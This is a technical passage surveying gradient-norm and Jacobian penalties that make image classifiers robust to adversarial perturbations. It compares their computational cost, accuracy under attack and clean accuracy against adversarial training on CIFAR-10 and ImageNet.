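0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The budget ε is 4/255. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, σ = 0.225, so the budget in the same units is ε/σ. The penalty has a weight of 1.5ε/σ relative to the ordinary loss, which is 1.5 times the weight that follows from training only on images perturbed by the best single step. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance crashed if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. They started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

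### The finite-difference version

In 2019 Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks. They replaced it with a finite difference, which estimates a slope from the loss at two nearby points:

‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient, and h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. The algorithm is short:

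1. Compute L(x) and the input gradient g with one forward and one ordinary backward pass.
2. Set d = g/‖g‖₂, or d = 0 if the gradient is zero. Treat d as a constant from here on.
3. Compute the loss at the shifted image x + hd.
4. Square the difference quotient, multiply it by λ, and add it to L(x).
5. Backpropagate this total to the weights once, and update them.

Training uses two ordinary gradients instead of second derivatives. The gradient of L(x + hd) − L(x) with respect to the weights is the gradient at the shifted image minus the gradient at the original. Dividing this difference by h approximates the mixed second derivatives multiplied by d. Treating d as a constant does not affect the result when h is very small, because the loss already rises fastest along d, so turning d slightly leaves the slope unchanged to first order.

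For ℓ∞ attacks, the developer sets d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values. The slope along d is ‖g‖₁/√N, so the squared quotient approximates ‖g‖₁²/N, and λ absorbs the factor 1/N.

The approximation also penalises part of the linearisation error. The loss at the shifted image is L(x) + h‖g‖₂ + e, where e is the amount by which it exceeds the straight-line forecast. What the algorithm actually penalises is therefore

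(‖g‖₂ + e/h)²

Suppose the gradient norm is 2 and h is 0.01, so the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.02. If the loss rises by 0.025 instead, the quotient is 2.5 and the penalty, which is its square, is 6.25 rather than 4. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the slope or the upward curvature. Finlay and Oberman see this as an advantage over the exact method, because their bound on the minimum perturbation requires a small linearisation error as well as a small gradient.

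However, the effect covers only one direction and one very short distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step of 0.01 changes each pixel value by about 0.05 gray levels, while the usual attack budget is eight. A downward bend in the loss also lowers the penalty. If the loss rose by only 0.015 over that step, the penalty would be 2.25, although the gradient norm would still be 2. Finlay and Oberman found that the linearisation error of their networks fell at much larger distances, but they report no matching network trained with the exact penalty, so it is unclear how much the finite difference contributed.

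### Loss gradient, Jacobian or cross-Lipschitz constant

The penalties described so far act on the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the logits into one vector. Other penalties act on the logits separately. In the table, zₖ is the logit of class k, K is the number of classes, and v is a random vector of length 1. The last two columns give the number of backward passes to the pixels before the final pass to the weights.

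| Penalised quantity | Formula for one image | Passes for 10 classes | Passes for 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss gradient | ‖∇ₓL‖₂² | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian, exact | Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ‖₂² | 10 | 1,000 |
| Jacobian, one random projection | K‖∇ₓ(v · z)‖₂² | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | Σⱼ Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₂² | 10 | 1,000 |

The loss gradient takes little compute to calculate, but a model can lower the penalty on it by becoming more confident on its training images. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so the loss gradient is tiny when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, even if a small change to the image would move the logits a long way.

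Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, instead penalise the Jacobian of the logits. Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of its squared entries, and the training loss adds this up over the training images and takes the square root. The difference between two logit gradients is never longer than √2 times the Frobenius norm, so a small Jacobian limits how fast any wrong class's logit can catch up with the correct one's as the input changes. They apply the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so a developer can start from an existing model.

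Computing the squared Frobenius norm exactly takes a separate backward pass for every class, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) estimates it with a random projection instead. For each image, the method draws a random direction v in the space of logits z, computes the gradient of v · z, and multiplies its squared length by the number of classes, K. On average, this equals the squared Frobenius norm exactly. For example, in a two-class model whose logit gradients have squared lengths of 9 and 1, picking out the first logit gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18 and picking out the second gives 2 × 1 = 2, so the average is 10, the sum of the two squared lengths.

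A single estimate can be far off, but the errors largely cancel within a batch. With 100 images per batch and one projection per image, Hoffman and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm on MNIST as with the exact method. The penalty lowered the Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had also found that using a random projection did not reduce accuracy, and that penalising the logits worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities.

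*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also describes a version that uses random vectors in image space. This lets a developer leave out chosen directions, such as the direction of the image itself, which scales every pixel value by the same factor.

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) base their penalty on differences between logits, because only these differences determine the predicted class. Their local cross-Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖∇ₓz_c − ∇ₓzⱼ‖ within a given distance of the image, where c is the predicted class and j is any other class. As in Finlay and Oberman's Lipschitz bound, dividing z_c − zⱼ at the image by this constant gives a distance within which the label cannot change to j, provided that this distance is no larger than the one used to define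 the constant. The constant rapidly becomes harder to bound as layers are added, and they derive a bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. The penalty is easier to compute because it needs the gradients only at the training images.

Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their own penalty is cheaper because it involves K gradients, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty involves K(K − 1)/2 differences. That is 45 differences for ten classes and 499,500 for 1,000. But expanding the squares gives

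Σⱼ Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₂² = 2K Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ‖₂² − 2‖Σₖ ∇ₓzₖ‖₂²

so the same K gradients are enough for both. The identity also shows what separates the two penalties. The subtracted term is the sensitivity that all the logits share. It is harmless, and only the Jacobian penalty reduces it.

A penalty can also weight directions in the image instead of classes. Roth, Lucchi and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, penalise ½gᵀΣg, where Σ is a running average that records which pixel values attacks tend to change together. This gives more weight to directions that attacks use often. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the squared ℓ2 penalty. To save memory on images, they store Σ as a function of the distance between two pixels. Estimating Σ from plain loss gradients worked almost as well as running PGD, so the method does not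 need a slow attack at every step.

### Penalties on the linearisation error

None of these quantities directly limits how much the gradient changes as an attacker moves away from the image. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) introduces CURE, a method that penalises this change. The Hessian H describes the loss's curvature as a table of second derivatives with respect to every pair of pixel values. The sum of its squared entries equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random Gaussian directions z, but estimating that average well would take many directions, each with its own gradient computation.

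CURE uses a single direction and a finite difference:

L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂², with z = sign(∇ₓL(x)) / ‖sign(∇ₓL(x))‖₂

The choice of z is based on how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between them was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The step h has to be finite because the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature within one linear piece. A finite step can cross into the next piece, making the change in slope measurable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tune a trained network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), increasing h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five.

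This penalty controls how fast the gradient changes but does not directly penalize its size. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD, CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. In a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. At the time, these results suggested that lower curvature was a large part of why adversarial training works, and not just a side effect.

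*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* penalises the linearisation error itself, over the whole budget. Its local linearity measure for an image is

γ(ε, x) = max { |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)| : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

and the training loss is

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · ∇ₓL(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the forecast fails worst. Each training step starts from a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps to find δ*. The last term penalises the gradient only along δ*, so it is weaker than a full norm penalty. The paper shows, however, that for cross-entropy a small γ already implies a small gradient. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so a perturbation cannot move them enough to change the loss much without also bending it. If the correct class has probability 0.9 and γ is 0.05, the forecast change in the loss within the budget is at most √(2 × 0.05/0.9),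 or about 0.33. This holds only as far as the logits are close to linear in the image. In practice, adding the gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

The search for δ* resembles adversarial training but needs fewer steps. Adversarial training against one or two PGD steps can lower its loss by curving the loss surface so that the short attack fails. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under a stronger attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. Penalising γ alone with a two-step search gave 44.5% accuracy, because curving the loss surface increases the penalty.

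With the full loss, local linearity regularisation set a record on ImageNet in 2019. At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with two search steps kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The test used only the first 1,000 images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin transformer, a newer architecture, has since reached 56.1% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, every method in the 2019 paper's comparison kept less than 8%. That paper also tested CURE with stronger attacks on CIFAR-10. A published CURE network kept 37.6% accuracy at 8/255. One retrained with smooth activation functions kept 45.4%, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training and 51.1% for local linearity regularisation on the same architecture.

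Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, designed gradient alignment to make one-step adversarial training reliable. Their penalty is

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. It is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Gradient alignment therefore does not replace a norm penalty. The one-step adversarial examples already limit the size of the gradient, and the alignment term keeps its direction stable enough for a single step to remain a good attack.

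Without such a term, one-step training can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on FGSM examples, it had 52% accuracy against FGSM after 57 epochs but 9.8% against 100 steps of PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradient alignment prevents this collapse, including at larger budgets where starting FGSM from a random point does not.

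Penalising only the gradient norm can also make the loss more linear, at least close to the image. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin transformers, the average largest curvature was about 1,000,000 after ordinary training, 0.79 with the ℓ1 penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. A measure of linearisation error over random perturbations within 4/255 fell by a factor of about 190 with the penalty and 430 with adversarial training. Along the path of an attack, however, curvature rose much faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. An additional penalty on linearisation error would help most there, a short distance from the training images.

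### What the penalties cost

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give the cleanest cost comparison, because they trained the same Swin transformer on the same eight graphics processors. They count passes through the network per batch:

| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 8 | 2.94 |

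Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass. Each PGD step adds two more passes, so three-step adversarial training takes eight. The measured times closely match these counts. Training with the penalty takes 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and 63% as long as adversarial training.

Other measurements vary with the network and the method. All the figures below are multiples of ordinary training time.

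| Source | Penalty and setting | Penalty | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | Double backpropagation, small convolutional network | slightly over 2 | about 3 (one step) |
| Finlay and Oberman | Finite difference, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 5.3 to 5.9 (seven steps) |
| Finlay and Oberman | Finite difference, ImageNet | 1.6 to 1.7 | not measured |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Projected Jacobian, small MNIST network | 1.3 | not measured |
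| Hoffman and colleagues | Projected Jacobian, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | about 2 | not measured |

Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Their ImageNet runs took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. Ross and Doshi-Velez's training curves suggested that penalised networks may need more batches to converge, as well as more time per batch. Double backpropagation also has to store more of the calculation than ordinary training does, but the Swin result shows that it can handle large networks on current hardware.

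Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. Their count covers only computing the penalty. Because the penalty consists of input gradients, updating the weights also requires second derivatives, so CURE reduces computation by less than a factor of five.

How much training time a penalty saves also depends on which adversarial training it is compared with. On ImageNet, local linearity regularisation took 7 hours and adversarial training with 30 PGD steps took 36, both on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, four steps gave 45.9% accuracy under attack and sixteen gave 46.1%, so fewer steps might have been enough on ImageNet too. In the Swin experiment, the norm penalty took 37% less time than three-step adversarial training. One-step adversarial training would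 take only four passes by the same count, one fewer than the penalty, so the penalty's main advantage over it is stability. Adding gradient alignment makes one-step training stable but removes its speed advantage, because it also requires differentiating input gradients.

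## Measured effects on attack success and perturbation size

Gradient-norm penalties make image classifiers harder to attack, but estimates of the effect range from a slight improvement to about 90% of what adversarial training achieves. The estimates differ partly because attacks became stronger between 2017 and 2024, and partly because the penalties protect much better against small perturbations than large ones. The activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, also makes a large difference.

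### Early results under weaker attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They attacked with FGSM, a version of FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong class, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels at a time. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples built on other networks well. Adversarial training with FGSM sometimes did slightly better than the penalty up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, but the penalty generally did better beyond that.

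These results are for black-box attacks, and Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty's weight to maximise accuracy on this same kind of transferred example. They acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. Examples built on a penalised network also fooled all the other networks equally well.

In a pilot study, 11 people judged which digit each altered image most plausibly showed. Every image had made its network predict the digit the attacker wanted. For MNIST images altered with JSMA, the participants agreed with the attacker's digit for 16.4% of the images that fooled a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. For SVHN images altered with a repeated targeted attack, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Some of the attacks on penalised networks had therefore changed the digit itself, and counting these as successes makes the network look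 weaker than it is. With so few participants, the size of this effect is uncertain.

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured perturbation size instead. Their figures give the average perturbation that DeepFool needed, as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
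| Adversarial | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the average perturbation found by DeepFool without reducing accuracy. But the comparison with adversarial training is weak, because Jakubovitz and Giryes used the early form from Goodfellow and colleagues, which hardly changed the perturbation on CIFAR-10. Later experiments with seven-step adversarial training increased the average perturbation more than fivefold. DeepFool can also miss closer adversarial examples, and the paper tested only two other attacks, FGSM and JSMA. The Jacobian penalty did best against FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST,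 but the input-gradient penalty did better against JSMA on MNIST.

### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman tested their penalties much harder. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, a decision-based attack that uses no gradients, and LogBarrier, which does not rely on the gradient at the original image. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the four attacks found. PGD found it for most images, but another attack found a smaller one for a significant share.

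Their CIFAR-10 networks were ResNeXt-34 models with ReLU units. They trained separate networks for the two norms, with a squared ℓ1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks and a squared ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks:

| Training | Clean error | Error at ℓ∞ 2/255 | Error at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Mean ℓ2 perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 0.12 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | not given |
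| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | not given |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 8.03% | not given | not given | 0.63 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 20.31% | not given | not given | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 0.66 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 0.74 |

The strong ℓ2 penalty increased the mean perturbation nearly sevenfold, more than either kind of adversarial training, but it also raised clean error by 16 percentage points. The comparison favours the penalty because both kinds of adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks rather than ℓ2 ones.

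The network trained adversarially at 2/255 had a lower error than the one trained with the strong ℓ1 penalty, by 2.9 points on clean images, 1.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255 and 4.8 points at 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 widened the gap at that budget to 12.7 points. The penalty's advantage was that training took less than half as long.

Randomised smoothing provides further evidence that does not depend on how good the attacks were. In this method, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority gives an ℓ2 distance within which the vote provably cannot change, except for a small chance of error from sampling. At a distance of 0.5, smoothing left 63% of images without a correct, guaranteed label with the strong ℓ2-penalty network, compared with 92% with the undefended one. Two earlier methods designed for smoothing left 57%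 and 43%. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single prediction by the network, but the improvement would be hard to explain if the penalty had only obstructed gradient-based attacks.

On ImageNet, the results seem to conflict. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with the squared ℓ2 penalty and counted an answer as wrong only if the network's top five classes did not include the correct one. The stronger penalty raised the mean ℓ2 perturbation from 0.55 to 1.75 but left error under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 almost unchanged, at 95.93%. Error on clean images rose from 6.94% to 10.26%.

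Both results can hold because the attack budget of eight levels is much larger than the penalised network's mean minimum perturbation. An ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, so changing each by eight levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 12.2, seven times the penalised network's mean of 1.75. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 1.75 changes each value by only 1.15 levels, and one of length 0.55, the mean without the penalty, changes each by 0.36. The penalty therefore moved the typical adversarial example from about a third of a level away to just over one level, still well inside the budget of eight. This conversion is rough because the smallest adversarial perturbations are not spread evenly. At 2/255, which is closer to these distances, the penalty reduced error from 90.21% to 52.79%.

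On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same 8/255 budget allows an ℓ2 length of only 1.74, about twice the mean of 0.81 that the strong ℓ2 penalty achieved. This helps explain why penalties have a visible effect at that budget on CIFAR-10 but hardly any on ImageNet.

### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

The best published result for a penalty on unperturbed ImageNet images comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They started from an ordinary pre-trained Swin transformer and trained it for 100 epochs with their ℓ1 penalty. For comparison, they trained the same model adversarially with three PGD steps at 4/255. Accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack was as follows:

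| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grows with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255. For budgets up to 32/255, they used 100 steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack to save computation, and adversarial training stayed ahead by less than ten points throughout. A small gap at the largest budgets means little, because both accuracies approach zero.

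The two networks' gradients at clean images do not explain the difference, since their mean ℓ2 norm was 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Along the path of an attack, the penalised network started with a slightly lower loss than the adversarially trained one, but its loss and gradient soon became larger than the other network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images, where the penalty is applied. The size of the gradient at clean images is therefore a poor way to rank two robust networks.

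The direction of the gradient also matters. In another experiment, they trained a network so that the gradient of a class score followed the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. The network had 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its robustness was about three-fifths that of an adversarially trained network.

A network trained to have small gradients could simply be good at stalling gradient-based attacks, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several checks for gradient masking:

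- AutoAttack, their main test, does not depend solely on the gradient of the cross-entropy, which the penalty flattens.
- Adding further attacks raised the attack success rate by only 0.08 points, and doubling the number of iterations raised it by 0.02.
- PGD examples built on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while examples built on the penalised network itself left it with 54%. If masking had stalled the direct attack, the transferred examples would probably have done better.
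- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a small residual network and a perturbation size of 8/255, gave a similar result. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 46.66% to 39.60% for the penalised network and from 48.85% to 42.05% for the adversarially trained one. The drops of 7.1 and 6.8 points are almost equal, so PGD had not overestimated the penalised network's robustness much more than the other's. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely, although none of the attacks was designed specifically for this defence.

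### The activation-function experiment

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked why their penalty worked so much better than earlier ones. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Swin transformers use GELU, which follows nearly the same curve but bends gradually around zero. SiLU is another smooth alternative.

To isolate this difference, they took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with a GELU or a SiLU. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs and gave the original ReLU network the same extra training. They then trained one copy of each network with the gradient penalty and another with three-step adversarial training, for 50 epochs. The batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, kept fixed statistics so that they would not affect the comparison. AutoAttack had a budget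 of 4/255:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23.2 points with the gradient-norm penalty and by 1.0 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network failed to become robust and also lost most of its ability to classify clean images.

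Their explanation is that gradient descent on the penalty requires the input gradient to change smoothly as the weights change, which it doesn't in a ReLU network. A ReLU unit has a slope of 0 when its input is −0.01 and a slope of 1 when its input is 0.01. The derivative of the slope is zero at both points, so the weight update doesn't account for the possibility that a tiny change will switch the unit on or off and abruptly alter the input gradient. GELU's slope is 0.5 at zero and changes there at a rate of about 0.8, so the update can account for the change. Adversarial training is less sensitive to ReLU's corner at zero because it differentiates the loss itself, which has no jumps.

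This explains part of the earlier failures, but not all of them. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU throughout, and their strong ℓ1 penalty still left a CIFAR-10 network with 91% clean accuracy and considerable robustness. Their finite-difference method may have helped, because it compares the loss at two points and so detects some units that switch on or off between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three activations. Their experiment shows that, under their recipe, a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training is too strong for a ReLU network, but a weaker penalty might have worked better.

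Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that unsuitable learning rates and optimisers, which can make even smooth networks fail, may also have held back earlier researchers.

The architecture accounts for most of the improvement in the absolute scores. Moving from the GELU ResNet-50 to the Swin transformer, with its longer training, raised robust accuracy from 30.00% to 51.58% with the penalty and from 32.64% to 56.12% with adversarial training. The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in both architectures, so smooth activations, rather than the newer architecture or longer training, explain how it came close to adversarial training.

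The earlier comparison of CURE networks gives this some support, because the network with smooth activations also kept more accuracy under attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines the related question of how sharply an activation function should bend, and tests with AutoAttack.

### The price in clean accuracy

The penalty lowered the Swin transformer's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, slightly less than the 7.0 points lost with adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest they reached by changing the weight, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points to 76.2%. At that setting, the network had lower clean and robust accuracy than the adversarially trained one.

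On CIFAR-10, the penalty appears to offer a better trade-off than adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 89.38% to 77.74% with the penalty and to 69.81% with adversarial training, which achieved only 2.45 points more robust accuracy. However, this adversarially trained network is a weak baseline. The one that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 has 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than the penalised network's, although it is also a larger network.

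A penalty can also be too strong to be useful. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that heavily penalised networks tend to have the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. These networks lose no accuracy under attack because they barely respond to their input. Reports of a penalty's robustness should therefore include clean accuracy, because the drop under attack is misleading on its own.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

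A recent result shows how much the outcome of these comparisons depends on the budget. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe a penalty that is related to gradient-norm penalties but is not one, because it needs no input gradients. At each layer, they record how the ReLU units alter the signal, then pass that alteration through the later layers with the ReLUs left out. This gives a direction in which the logits are likely to be sensitive. Training then shifts the logits along each of these directions by a random amount and penalises any departure from the network's original prediction.

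They tested the method on MNIST against adversarial training with three and 40 PGD steps. AutoAttack's ℓ2 budgets were fractions of each image's own ℓ2 norm:

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary | New penalty | Three-step adversarial | 40-step adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
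| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Clean accuracy was about 99.5% for all four models. Johnson and Rim report that their method matches three-step training up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. But at 0.02 the attack fools fewer than one in a hundred additional images even without a defence, so no method can improve accuracy much. At 0.15, where the attack is effective, 40-step training leads their method by 15.7 points. Adversarial training was also ahead at every ℓ∞ budget they tested. They attribute their method's decline at larger budgets to its reliance on which ReLUs are active at the clean image, because larger perturbations change which ones are active.

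The same pattern appears among current ImageNet defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* tested ten networks in July 2026, on 1,000 images each. The network released by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, with 53.9%, just ahead of an adversarially trained network with 53.8%. A separate set of minimum-norm attacks left it with 54.1% at the same budget, so they exposed no weakness that AutoAttack had missed. But it ranked only fourth over the whole range of ℓ∞ budgets, and a network with 45.2% at 4/255 overtook it at larger budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the minimum-norm attacks reduced its accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 31.3% for the best network.

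That result may not be due to the penalty alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained an adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty applied to adversarial inputs. This version reached 56.49% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 56.12% for adversarial training. The score of 53.9% lies between the results for the two versions and, because it was measured on 1,000 images, could have come from either.

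The figure to compare for the penalty on clean images alone is therefore 51.58%. Adversarial training of a larger Swin transformer has reached 59.56% at the same budget, and more than half of that eight-point difference remains when both methods use the base-size network.

The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10. Two of the networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* kept 67.8% accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 39.60% for the penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Most of this 28-point gap has causes other than the penalty, because the same small network reached only 42.05% when trained adversarially.

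Among competing defences, one-step adversarial training is closest to the gradient penalty in the computation it needs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a wider network. With plain FGSM training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00%, but a version that changes the norm used to build the training examples kept 42.43%, with 79.81% accuracy on clean images. Both figures are slightly better than those for the gradient penalty, but because the networks differ in size, they do not show which method is better.

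## Small gradients without robustness

In the Swin transformer experiment, the gradient-norm penalty made the mean input gradient about 90 times smaller, and the network became much harder to attack. But rescaling the logits can also shrink a network's gradient without changing any of its adversarial examples.

### Rescaled logits and saturated probabilities

Take a two-class model whose logits are linear in the image. The correct logit leads by 5, and a perturbation of unit length can reduce that lead by at most 100, so the nearest error is 5/100 = 0.05 away. Multiplying or dividing both logits by 10 gives these values:

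| Logits | Lead | Slope of the lead | Distance to nearest error | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided by 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| Original | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.0067 | 0.67 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Dividing the logits by 10 would make a penalty on the squared Jacobian 100 times smaller without changing any adversarial examples. Ordinary training discourages this scaling because it raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.0067 to 0.47.

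The gradient of the cross-entropy moves the other way and almost disappears when the logits grow. Croce and Hein write it as

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them, and y for the correct class. When the softmax saturates, p_y is close to 1, so every term is multiplied by a number near zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y − 1 rounds to exactly zero once the lead passes about 17, and the other probabilities follow at about 100. A penalty on the loss gradient may therefore encourage saturation. Only the training images that the network gets wrong push back, and a large network has few of those.

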